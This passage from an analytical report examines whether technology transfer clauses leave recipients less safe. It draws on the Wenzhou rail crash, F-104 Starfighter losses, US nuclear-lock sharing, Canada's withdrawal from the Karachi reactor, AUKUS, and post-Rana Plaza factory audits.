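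The inquiry traced the faulty equipment to a design institute of the state-owned China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation (CRSC). Han (2012), in a trade-press account of the findings, reports that the institute never set up a formal development team for the LKD2-T1 and did not assess or test it thoroughly. CRSC failed to supervise the institute, and the Ministry of Railways let CRSC install the equipment at Wenzhou South before testing had finished. The inquiry also criticised railway staff for their response to the failure. According to Railway Gazette, it held 54 people responsible, including Liu, who had already lost his job over corruption charges.

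The institute could draw on foreign practice, because China developed its train control system after studying the European one. Li and colleagues report that the station equipment was rated SIL4, the most demanding grade in the international standard, but such a rating is reliable only if the testing behind it is sound. The Chinese railway seems to have adopted the written safety standard without enough of the judgement and authority needed to keep an untested product out of a station. Of these accidents, this one comes closest to the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

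Within days of the crash, the new head of the Shanghai railway bureau blamed a badly designed signalling system and inexperienced, undertrained staff (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). Li and colleagues add that the dispatcher was on a twelve-hour shift, that the rules for emergencies were inadequate, and that staff trusted the equipment to fail safe.

But the clause is an unlikely cause. China obtained the trains by trading market access for technology, and the trains worked. The part that failed, the LKD2-T1, was designed in China, which had kept much of the signalling work for domestic firms. If foreign signalling engineers had developed it jointly with CRSC, as foreign train makers did with their partners, somebody might have insisted on finishing the tests. The ministry's hurry and its demand for local products explain the accident better than any transfer of know-how. *The important revelation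 of "7·23" passenger train accident* (Sun, 2012) drew similar lessons, calling for tighter control over how firms develop new railway products and how the railway approves them.

### Hitachi's concealed components

Three months before the official report, Areddy and Shirouzu described a different weakness in China's signalling in the Wall Street Journal article *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology*. They reported that Hitachi of Japan had sold components to Hollysys, a Beijing supplier of signalling systems, but had concealed their inner workings and withheld the blueprints because it feared that Chinese engineers would copy the technology. A senior Hitachi executive said it was "generally a mystery" how Hollysys could build the parts into a larger safety system without knowing how they worked. Officially, Hitachi said that it had explained the components and believed that Hollysys fully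 understood them.

These parts belonged to the protection system on board the trains, which Hollysys supplied. The equipment that failed, the LKD2-T1, was in the station and came from CRSC. The onboard system on the first train stopped it when the track signals went wrong. The one on the second train did not intervene because the station equipment was signalling that the line was clear. Hollysys said that its equipment on both trains had worked normally.

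The concealed parts did not cause the crash, but they show how a supplier's caution could make a recipient less safe, because engineers find it harder to test and repair a component they cannot see inside. IEEE Spectrum noted that Hollysys also made controls for Chinese nuclear power stations, and asked whether those systems worked as promised and whether their suppliers, including Hollysys, would know if they did not. Hitachi told the Journal that its contract with Hollysys was not a technology-transfer deal, in which it would have been expected to share technical details. A stronger clause might have improved safety by obliging Hitachi to explain its product, but it would also have helped Hollysys copy it.

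Areddy and Shirouzu also report an account from a European engineer who worked on installing a Hollysys system on another line. An onboard display kept freezing and showing old information. The operators did not want to cancel the opening ceremony, so they started passenger service and assigned somebody to sit in the cab and check that the seconds on the display's clock kept moving. They fixed the fault later. The staff had noticed the problem and understood why it was dangerous, so what they lacked was the willingness to delay an opening rather than technical knowledge.

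### The Chinese network after Wenzhou

After the crash the government suspended approvals of new high-speed lines, ordered a two-month safety review and reduced train speeds. The safety record since then has been excellent for a railway that carries billions of passengers a year. The network has grown from about 8,400 km to around 50,000 km with no comparable collision. In 2022 a high-speed train derailed after a landslide in Guizhou province, killing the driver.

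China's accident record compares well with those of the countries that supplied its trains. Japan's bullet trains had carried passengers for almost fifty years without a fatal accident by 2013, as Fortune noted, but Germany, which also sold trains to China, had a derailment in 1998 that killed 101 people. If safety practice on Chinese railways lagged behind capability, it did so for less than a decade, and the very public disaster at Wenzhou seems to have been enough to close most of the gap. Chinese carmakers improved quickly in much the same way after embarrassing crash tests, although those tests, unlike the Wenzhou crash, put no passengers at risk.

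### The F-104 in five air forces

A single accident cannot show whether recipients of a technology have more accidents than others do. The F-104 Starfighter allows a rough comparison, because many air forces flew it and several countries built it. The American company Lockheed designed it in the 1950s as a light, very fast interceptor with tiny wings, which left pilots little room for error at low speed. West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan manufactured it under licence. Spain did not build any, and received its 21 aircraft from the United States as military aid.

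| Air force | Main work | Aircraft lost | Share lost | Losses per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Low-level attack, reconnaissance, interception | 292 of 916 | 32% | About 15 |
| Italy (to 1997) | Interception and low-level attack | 137 of about 360 | 38% | About 15 |
| Canada | Low-level attack and reconnaissance in Europe | 110 of 238 | 46% | No reliable total |
| Japan | Interception | About 36 of 230 | 16% | No reliable total |
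| Spain | Interception | 0 of 21 | 0% | 0, in 17,500 hours |

At first sight this looks like strong support for the hypothesis, since the four countries with a licence lost between 16% and 46% of their aircraft and the one without a licence lost none. But the share of aircraft lost depends heavily on how much they flew. Spain kept its Starfighters for only seven years and flew each one for an average of about 830 hours, against more than 2,000 in West Germany. At the West German loss rate, Spain would have expected to lose 2.6 aircraft:

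17,500 × 15 ÷ 100,000 = 2.6

With an expected loss of 2.6, the chance of losing none is about 7%. Spain's record was good, but an air force with the West German loss rate could have matched it with some luck.

Canada, which has the worst figure in the table, probably lost no more Starfighters per flying hour than West Germany, and may have lost fewer. Canadian Starfighters had flown about 6,000 hours each by the time they retired, roughly three times as many as German ones.

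Differences in mission explain much of the remaining difference in losses. West Germany wanted one aircraft to do almost everything, including low-level nuclear attack, so Lockheed produced a heavier version with more electronics. A pilot with engine trouble at high altitude has time to restart the engine or eject, but a pilot a hundred metres above the ground has only a few seconds. Canada had an experienced air force and its own aircraft industry, but its crews also flew low over central Europe, and it too lost many aircraft. Japan and Spain mostly used theirs for interception.

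Bad weather made low flying more dangerous. Many West German pilots learned to fly the Starfighter in Arizona, under clear skies and over open desert, then went home to low cloud, rain and hills. The supplier had trained them well, but for conditions they seldom met at home. Spain had better weather and an easier mission, and it chose experienced pilots for its small fleet, so the effects of these three factors cannot be separated.

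The comparison with the supplier fits the hypothesis least well. The US Air Force had about 30 major F-104 accidents per 100,000 flying hours, around twice the rate at which West Germany and Italy lost their F-104s. The measures differ slightly, because a major accident does not always destroy the aircraft. The Americans also flew the earliest models, which had less reliable engines. Even so, the recipients do not appear to have been less safe than the country that sold them the licence.

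### West Germany's reforms

West Germany's average also obscures a very bad period, with more than two dozen Starfighters lost in 1965 alone. Its air force had existed only since 1956, and many of its senior pilots had not flown between 1945 and the mid-1950s. It then received hundreds of complicated aircraft within a few years. It had too few experienced mechanics, left aircraft outdoors where damp got into the electronics, and gave pilots too few flying hours to stay in practice.

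In 1966 the head of the air force left after criticising the purchase in public. His successor, Johannes Steinhoff, a wartime fighter pilot, obtained wider powers before taking the job and grounded the fleet for a time. Under Steinhoff the air force increased training, improved maintenance and modified the aircraft. It also replaced the American ejection seat with a British one, which saved pilots but could not prevent crashes. Annual losses fell from their 1965 peak, even though the fleet was flying more.

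Steinhoff probably does not deserve all the credit, because most air forces have fewer crashes as they get used to a new aircraft. But West Germany improved without giving up the licence or the mission, so the licence cannot have been the reason losses stayed high. In the early 1960s, the factories delivered aircraft faster than the air force could train people to fly and maintain them. Buying the same number of finished aircraft from Lockheed would have caused the same problem.

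India built most of its Soviet-designed MiG-21s under licence and had more than 400 accidents with them before it retired the last in 2025. That total is weak evidence of how the licence affected safety, because India flew the aircraft for about sixty years and for decades its pilots had no modern jet trainer.

### Cases chosen because of an accident

People study Bhopal and Wenzhou because of what went wrong there, so both cases are poor guides to how often things go wrong. Suppose a country has 100 chemical plants, 80 of them obtained through technology transfer clauses, and every plant is equally likely to have a disaster. On average, four out of five disasters would happen at plants with clauses. Someone reading only the reports on five such disasters might well conclude that clauses cause disasters, although in this example they make no difference.

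Hindsight adds to the problem. Investigators who know that a tank leaked will search the files for warnings about that tank, and in any large plant they will probably find some. The 61 hazards that Union Carbide's auditors listed in 1982 look damning now, but judging how damning they are would require audits of similar plants that never had a serious leak. Those audits could easily list just as many hazards.

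The people who write about an accident often have a stake in the explanation. When Union Carbide proposed its sabotage theory, it faced enormous compensation claims. The Indian government was suing the company, and victims were suing the government. In China, workers broke up the wrecked carriages within 48 hours of the collision, before investigators could examine them properly. Critics of the official report said it put too much blame on officials who were already in custody over other matters. The report also did not explain exactly how lightning could disable the signalling equipment, or whether the railway had the same fault elsewhere.

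Successful transfers leave much less written evidence. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary also made batteries under the same national rules on ownership and foreign staff, but few people outside the company have had a reason to study how safely it made them. The F-104 evidence partly avoids this problem because it includes flying hours without accidents and one air force that lost no aircraft. But researchers return to the F-104 because it was notorious. Belgium, the Netherlands, Turkey and South Korea later assembled the American F-16 under licence, and nobody cites that as a warning about technology transfer.

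## Archival evidence on sharing nuclear safety technology

At Bhopal and on China's railways, safety knowledge came with a technology that the recipient wanted for other reasons. In a few cases involving nuclear weapons, a government considered sending only safety technology, because the other country already had the bomb. Archives and officials' recollections show why governments sometimes refused.

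Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the most systematic study of these decisions, uses archival documents and 20 interviews to examine four occasions when the United States could have helped another nuclear power prevent accidents or unauthorised use of its weapons. An accident or a stolen weapon abroad could start a war, so the United States had reason to help even an enemy. Ding argues that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two countries' experts already worked together.

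| | Little existing cooperation | Established cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Shared with the Soviet Union, 1961–63 | No case |
| **Complex technology** | Withheld from China in the 1990s and Pakistan in 1998–2003 | Shared with Russia, 1994–2007 |

Four decisions could fit this pattern by chance. The archives and interviews help because they show what officials were worried about when they made them.

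### The first coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Around 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons. The early locks were fairly simple switches that kept a circuit open until somebody entered the right combination.

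The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this episode as a precedent for AI safety contacts with China. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Americans shared the idea of a lock and the reasons for wanting one, but no drawings or components. A country that could build a hydrogen bomb could build a combination switch without them, whereas Collins's physicists could not build a laser from published descriptions. The Soviet Union did later install coded locks, although it is hard to know how much American hints contributed.

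### Why later devices required trust

Designers later made American locks much harder to bypass by placing them deep inside the weapon, using longer codes and limiting the number of wrong guesses. Other safety methods changed the weapon's explosive parts. One-point safety means that a weapon will produce no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off at any single point, as it might in a crash. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a fire or a fall. A recipient cannot add either to a finished weapon, because both affect how designers arrange the core and the explosive around it.

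Ding argues that such methods depend on tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries would have to work together on the details of nuclear weapons. An American who explains how to protect a lock from tampering also suggests how to tamper with an American lock. The recipient's engineers can't get useful advice about a weakness without revealing it to a foreign government that might want to exploit it. Safety knowledge also overlaps with design knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi found with neutronics.

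In Ding's account, the necessary trust comes from earlier work on less sensitive subjects. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons laboratories began cooperating on basic science and the protection of nuclear material. In December 1994 their governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. By then some of the scientists had been visiting one another's laboratories for more than two years.

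Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, had no comparable relationship with American weapons scientists. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon, but they withheld the advanced locks. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material. Pakistan could accept helicopters without revealing how its weapons worked, but its officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

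### China's requests for help

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a participant's account of the Chinese case. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and campaigned for the cooperation he describes, so he is not a neutral witness.

Chinese weapons scientists had asked for coded locks by 1982. That year Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited their test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and took the request back to Washington. By Agnew's account, the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

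Hecker went to China twice in 1994. Between the visits, he and his colleagues concluded in a white paper that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which the United States had used in some of its weapons since the late 1970s.

China had tested its first bomb thirty years earlier. The Soviet Union helped in the 1950s but then withdrew, and Hecker describes the later programme as mainly China's own work, with some legal and illicit foreign acquisitions. So China acquired most of this capability without a technology transfer clause, but its safety technology still lagged far behind. This counts against the claim that the clause itself causes the gap.

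In 1994, Hecker planned to begin with scientific research, "to build trust and a working relationship", and he also recommended work on weapons safety, in which his Chinese hosts had shown particular interest. The State Department limited the initial programme to nonproliferation and the protection and accounting of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies oversaw it, and many in Washington worried about espionage and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The Los Alamos scientists lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers. They hoped success in the permitted areas would eventually let them return to weapons safety.

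In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the Chinese government ended all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information on several American weapons and had probably used it in its own designs. But the panel advised against giving up scientific contacts, because they could improve safety and control over weapons.

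An attempt to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons programme, wanted the United States to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial".

China meanwhile improved its weapons' safety by other means. Its scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and in July 1996 China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosive in its last test. The same test series helped it develop smaller, lighter warheads. China also turned to Russia, which the 1994 white paper suggested might already have helped with coded locks. But Hecker's later review of Russian publications found that the two countries'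 weapons institutes had worked together mostly on science relevant to weapons, and less on safety and security. By refusing to cooperate on weapons safety, the United States may therefore have left China with a partner that helped more with capability than with safety.

Civilian cooperation was more successful. On his first visit to the China Institute of Atomic Energy, in 1994, Hecker found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent", but he saw dramatic improvement over about forty later visits to China. Five Chinese specialists who had completed long stays at American laboratories by 1994 formed the core of China's system for tracking nuclear material. Before the 2008 Olympics, Chinese and American experts improved the physical protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities.

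Hecker believes that the exchanges greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he is unsure how far these habits spread to the weapons programme. The programme's staff may have had limited time for the subject. In 2004 a former head of the weapons academy told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material and related tasks.

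China and the United States opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. Official engagement has since broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which helped host an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

### Politics, law and alert levels

Political relations alone do not explain Ding's four cases. The United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks during a period that included the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, and it refused to give Pakistan advanced locks when the two countries were partners against terrorism. But Hecker's account makes it hard to treat technical cooperation as a separate cause. Chinese and American scientists were visiting each other and wanted to do more, but political decisions stopped them. A lack of trust between experts may explain why the United States could not share an advanced device in a particular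 year, but politics explains much of that distrust.

The law was an obstacle, but officials could interpret it in different ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping countries without recognised nuclear status to acquire them. China has that status because it tested a bomb before 1967. Russia has it too, and the United States made a formal agreement with Russia to discuss warhead safety. The treaty therefore cannot explain why the United States treated China and Russia differently. The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan because the treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear power.

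Some officials feared that safety technology could create a new danger by encouraging governments to keep weapons ready to fire. A government that worries about accidents or theft may store its warheads in pieces, away from the missiles. If it gets reliable locks, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and put them on alert. This concern fits the refusals to Pakistan and China, which were both thought to keep warheads and missiles apart. It mattered less for Russia, which already had many weapons on alert.

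Three of the four cases therefore fit this explanation about as well as they fit Ding's. The Soviet case fits it less well, because the Soviet Union also kept many warheads in storage in the early 1960s and the United States told it about locks anyway. A fifth case, in which a country with weapons in storage had close technical ties with the United States, would better distinguish between the two explanations.

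### The Karachi reactor without its designer

Canada refused more broadly in the 1970s, when it ended support for a reactor it had already built. Canadian General Electric supplied the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant to Pakistan under a 1965 contract, and the plant started up in 1971. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, notes that Pakistan had no part in designing or building it. Canada's state nuclear company had agreed to support the plant for its whole life, and its support included information on health and safety.

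In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then asked its other customers for stricter guarantees. Pakistan would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or open its entire nuclear programme to inspection. As a result, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*, Canada cut off fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information on 23 December 1976. Canada wanted to limit Pakistan's access to nuclear weapons, but the technical information included what the operators needed to run the Karachi plant safely.

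According to Mian, the Karachi plant's energy availability, the share of its maximum output it was able to produce, fell from 40.5% in 1976 to 2.7% in 1979 and did not exceed 40% again until 1986. In *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, an account from the operator's side, Hussain counts 280 shutdowns in 23 years and blames the high rate mainly on the loss of the designer's support. Hussain's lifetime availability figure of 55.9% is much higher than Mian's 28.6%, probably because it measures the share of time the plant was available, even at reduced power. For years Karachi's electricity grid was too small to take the plant's full output.

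India's Rajasthan 1, an early Canadian reactor of similar design, also lost Canadian support and did even worse, with a lifetime energy availability of 23.1%. Canadian reactors in Argentina and South Korea, whose operators kept access to the supplier, achieved about 85%. But those reactors had later and better designs, so the loss of support does not explain the whole difference.

The effect on safety is harder to see. In early 1989 the plant spilled 40 tons of radioactive heavy water, almost a third of its stock, and operators discovered many ageing parts only when the parts failed. But the plant had problems before the embargo. In its first five years, most of which passed before Canada withdrew, 64 workers took in at least twice the permitted amount of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The operator reported an average radiation dose of 5.0 millisieverts per worker in 1972–76 and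 4.3 in 1977–89, against a usual annual limit of 50. These averages do not show that the embargo harmed workers, but they are a poor measure of the risk of a serious accident.

Hussain calls the embargo "a blessing in disguise". The plant's staff built up their own quality assurance division, inspection laboratory and training centres. Pakistan also learned to make reactor fuel, which the plant used from 1980. This made inspection harder. In 1981 the IAEA reported that it could no longer certify that nobody had diverted the plant's spent fuel, which contained plutonium. It could do so again only in 1983, after Pakistan accepted more monitoring. Canada's refusal interrupted safety support and pushed Pakistan to develop a capability it might otherwise have continued to import.

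### International help returns to Karachi

After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, governments and operators worried more about unsafe reactors in other countries. The Karachi plant joined two international associations of reactor operators in 1989. In May 1990 Canada agreed to help again, but only through the IAEA and only with safety measures that the agency had recommended. IAEA experts taught courses on safety culture in 1991, and the plant then began to analyse the root causes of important incidents. In 1993 Canadian specialists helped remove a sagging fuel channel and inspected others.

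Concern about the supplier's reputation probably helped to bring Canada back. Mian suggests that the Canadian nuclear industry feared that an accident at a reactor it had designed would hurt its business, even if it was no longer providing spare parts.

Canada found it hard to separate safety from operation. During refuelling, the reactor's fuelling machine forms part of the barrier that holds in the radioactive coolant. Hussain considered it essential to replace the machine's ageing parts, but the Canadian government did not count this as a safety issue. Mian cites a trade journal's statement that one "cannot clearly delineate between operational efficiency and safety" in a reactor.

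Safety assistance also helped keep an old plant running near a city of 10 million people. In November 1992 Canada's nuclear regulator advised, on limited information, that continued operation was "imprudent", although IAEA inspectors had found in 1985 and 1989 that the plant met the agency's operating standards. Mian also warned that Pakistan could have copied or diverted imported equipment for use in a reactor it was building to make plutonium for weapons, but gave no evidence that it did. Pakistan wanted to run the plant for ten years beyond its thirty-year design life, and ran it for longer than that. The reactor closed in August 2021, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*.

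### Submarine reactors with training and a regulator

A 1958 agreement, recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series, allowed the United States to sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant with spare parts. It also covered classified information on the plant's "safety features" and on how to design, manufacture and operate it. Britain put the plant into its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1963, and then built reactors of its own. The agreement is still in force, and the 2024 text published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials still covers naval propulsion.

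Australia is due to get nuclear submarines through AUKUS, the partnership it announced with the United States and Britain in 2021. The information-sharing agreement published by the UK government (2024) covers what the three countries need to build, operate, "regulate" and dispose of naval reactors. Under the agreement, the parties "may" exchange this information, so they are permitted but not required to share safety information.

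Training began years before Australia was due to receive a submarine. The first three Australian officers graduated from the US Navy's nuclear power school in July 2023, after about six months of classes. They then trained on a working reactor before joining American submarines. Defence Industry Europe's *Australia says AUKUS partners move closer to SRF-West* describes a maintenance organisation planned for Western Australia from mid-2026, which would service visiting American submarines and continue training Australian workers. Australian mechanics can therefore practise on submarines in active US service.

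Australia also set up a regulator in advance. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator opened on 1 November 2025 with 70 staff, according to Nuclear Australia (2025). The Australian Department of Defence's *An AUKUS milestone* (2025) says its rules draw on more than 70 years of American and British practice. On its first day, the regulator took over licences for the naval base in Western Australia from ARPANSA, the civilian radiation regulator. In December 2025 it received an application to prepare a site for nuclear work at the Osborne shipyard in South Australia, and it spent six months assessing the application with technical help from ARPANSA. Its independence is still open to question because it belongs to the same defence portfolio as the navy whose reactors it will regulate.

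Australia will also receive less capability than Britain did. The reactors are to arrive as sealed units that need no refuelling, and Australia has agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for them. It will learn to operate and maintain the reactors but not to design them. AUKUS shows that suppliers can plan to share extensive safety practices while withholding the most advanced capability.

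Britain and Australia are close allies of the United States, which also has its own interest in keeping their submarines safe, because an accident could make foreign ports less willing to accept American submarines. Pakistan could not have expected the same terms in 1976. Australia does not yet have a nuclear submarine, so its training and its regulator have not been tested by pressure from the navy to sail on schedule with a valve that may be faulty.

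## Trials and audit programmes that tried to transfer safety practice

The AUKUS partners expect Australia to learn safety practice from people who already have it, but nobody will know for years whether this has worked. Foreign buyers tried something similar in Bangladesh's garment factories, and an economist tested part of their programme in a randomised trial. Garment factories are much less dangerous than reactors, but the buyers tried to change how the factories handled safety without teaching them to make anything new, so the results show whether safety practice can be transferred on its own.

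### Safety committees in garment factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but factory managers told their workers to come in. Later that year Bangladesh changed its labour law to require a safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers. Half the members had to be workers, and the committee had to assess the factory's risks every quarter, but the government did little to enforce these rules.

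For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American buyers that included Walmart and Gap. The Alliance planned to enforce the rule requiring factories to have safety committees on its suppliers in stages, which let Boudreau choose at random who went first. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, of which 41 factories began the programme and 43 waited. Almost all the factories already had a committee, at least on paper.

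Four members of each committee in the programme received two days of training, and the committee drew up a schedule of tasks. For six months, the factory had to send proof within days of finishing each task. The Alliance checked by phone, email and in person, sometimes unannounced. A factory that kept failing to send proof risked losing all 29 buyers at once. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

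Boudreau combined related measures into indexes and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much factories differ from one another.

| Outcome, compared with factories that waited | About 5 months after the first visit | 3–4 months after intensive monitoring ended |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 higher | 0.22 higher |
| Safety indicators | 0.16 higher | 0.08 higher, could be chance |
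| Job satisfaction and well-being | 0.14 lower, weak evidence | 0.07 higher, could be chance |
| Wages and employment | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Output per hour worked | 4–6% higher, could be chance | 1–4% lower, could be chance |

The productivity figures leave out a factory in the waiting group that partly shut down during the trial.

The clearest change was in the committees' activities. By the second visit, 56% of committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were somewhat more likely to wear protective equipment and use machines with guards. At the 62 factories with usable records, about 15% fewer workers visited the medical clinic each day. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, but the increase was in minor injuries, probably because people reported more of them.

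The committees cost the factories little, and Boudreau can rule out an early fall in productivity of more than about 3%. But they did not clearly benefit the factories either, which may be why so few owners had bothered with them. In the contractor model, C₁₂ would be close to zero because safety work neither helped nor hindered production. Somebody outside the factories therefore had to insist on it.

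Most of the gains came in factories where managers already met workers often to discuss production. Compliance rose by 0.36 in these factories and by 0.08 in the rest, where workers' job satisfaction fell. The safety indicators differed in the same direction (0.23 against 0.06), but that difference could be due to chance. This looks like another example of absorptive capacity, with management in place of engineering skill.

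Even close monitoring missed many problems. Alliance records showed a risk assessment at 13 factories where Boudreau's team found that the committee had not done one. At a few of these factories, managers had done the assessment without the committee, and a couple of factories had falsified the record. The trial also recorded no deaths, so it cannot show whether stronger committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza.

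### Inspections and the threat of lost orders

European buyers went further than the Alliance by signing the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Its engineers inspected buildings, wiring and fire exits, and its members stopped buying from factories that refused to make repairs. *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) found that the Accord achieved much more on safety than the Sustainability Compact, the main public reform of the same period.

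The threat of losing orders seems to have been essential. Ahsan and Iqbal (2025), in *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?*, attribute the repairs largely to this threat, since the factories had to pay for the work themselves. Amengual and Distelhorst studied Gap's suppliers in several countries and found that suppliers improved their compliance after failing an audit if the failure came with a threat to reduce orders.

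A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020 after what The Daily Star calls a long legal battle to make the Accord leave. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories. By the end of June, inspectors had listed 156,325 hazards and confirmed that factories had corrected 81% of them. They found 39% of the hazards on return visits, so a single inspection of each factory would have missed a large share. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reports that more than a decade after the Rana Plaza collapse, only 665 of 1,800 factories had fixed everything on their first list.

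The Accord's audits did not originally cover boilers, and in 2017 one exploded at a factory in the programme, killing at least ten people. Inspectors have since listed 23,871 boiler defects. Factories report that they have dealt with 73%, but the council has confirmed only 13%, partly because routine follow-up began only in June 2025. The council has been stricter with the 641 boilers that had critical defects. Factories have repaired 51% of these and shut down the other 49%, some of them permanently.

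Bangladesh has had no garment disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza since 2013. That is encouraging, but such disasters are rare anywhere, and there is no comparison group to show how many the inspections prevented. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared the business results of 179 firms in the two programmes with those of 143 firms outside them, before and after. It found higher labour productivity but no effect on profit or access to markets, so an owner would have had little financial reason to join voluntarily.

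The programmes may also have done serious economic harm. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* compares Bangladesh with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the collapse. It estimates that the response to Rana Plaza left the country with 33% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28% fewer garment jobs by 2017. These estimates do not contradict Boudreau, whose trial tested only the committees, in factories that had survived the first years of inspections. But they mean some of the improvement in average safety may have come from the worst factories closing rather than adopting safer practices.

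### How taught practices lapse

The garment programmes kept up their pressure for years. In India, by contrast, economists paid consultants to improve management at cotton-weaving firms and then left. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back nine years later to see which improvements remained, and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020).

Bloom and colleagues ran the original experiment between 2008 and 2010 with 28 plants in 17 firms. Consultants spent about five months in the treated plants introducing practices such as scheduled maintenance, records of defects and tidier factory floors. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Some of these practices also serve safety, though they were not labelled as safety practices, and four of them appear on Boudreau's safety checklist.

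After nine years the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more than the comparison plants. The most common explanations were that a manager had left or that the firm's directors no longer had time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had reached other firms.

If the practices lapsed at a steady rate, the plants lost about 7% of those remaining each year:

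0.5^(1/9) ≈ 0.926

At that rate, an auditor who visited every two years would find that about 14% of the practices had lapsed since the last visit, and one who visited every four years would find about 26%. Safety practices might lapse faster than these did, because customers will eventually complain if a weaving firm stops recording defects, while a lapsed safety practice may not prompt complaints.

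The Soviet-trained steel plants kept their habits better, perhaps because they had years of training rather than months and then opened their own schools. A firm with a school can replace supervisors who leave, so it is less likely to lose a practice when one manager resigns.

### Audits of aviation regulators and airlines

A country that buys airliners also comes under outside inspection that continues long after the sale. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed other governments' aviation regulators if their airlines fly to the United States or want to. The FAA examines a regulator's legal powers, the number and training of its inspectors, and whether the regulator makes airlines fix problems. If the regulator fails, the country's airlines can keep their existing American routes but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot use their own flight numbers to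 sell seats on that country's airlines.

The FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014, when the Indian regulator had too few full-time inspectors. The Indian cabinet had approved 75 more posts that month, and India regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico, downgraded in 2021, took more than two years to regain its rating, and Thailand, downgraded in 2015, took more than nine. Bhopal's factory inspectors were just as overstretched, but no foreign government was threatening India's chemical exports because of it. An outsider can evidently push a country to strengthen its regulator, the layer of safety practice that a private supplier cannot provide. The FAA has much less influence over a country whose airlines don't want to fly to the United States.

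The rating measures oversight rather than accidents, which are too rare in most countries to show whether a downgrade made flying safer. There are more data on airlines. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has run an operational safety audit since 2003. An airline must correct every finding to join its register and normally repeat the audit every two years. In 2024, registered airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for unregistered airlines.

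That gap could exist even if the audit did nothing. An airline that already meets the standards can pass cheaply and use the result to attract partners, while one that expects to fail has good reason not to apply. Suppose that careful airlines operate half of all flights and have 0.8 accidents per million, and that careless airlines operate the other half and have 1.8. If 90% of the careful flights and 10% of the careless ones are on registered airlines, the rates are:

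Registered: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 1.8) = 0.90

Unregistered: (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 1.8) = 1.70

These invented numbers produce almost the same gap as the real one, even though they assume the audit prevents no accidents. Registered airlines also tend to have newer aircraft and to fly where air traffic control is better. A fairer test would compare accident rates before and after the audit for airlines that took it only because IATA later made it a condition of membership.

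### Peer review among nuclear operators

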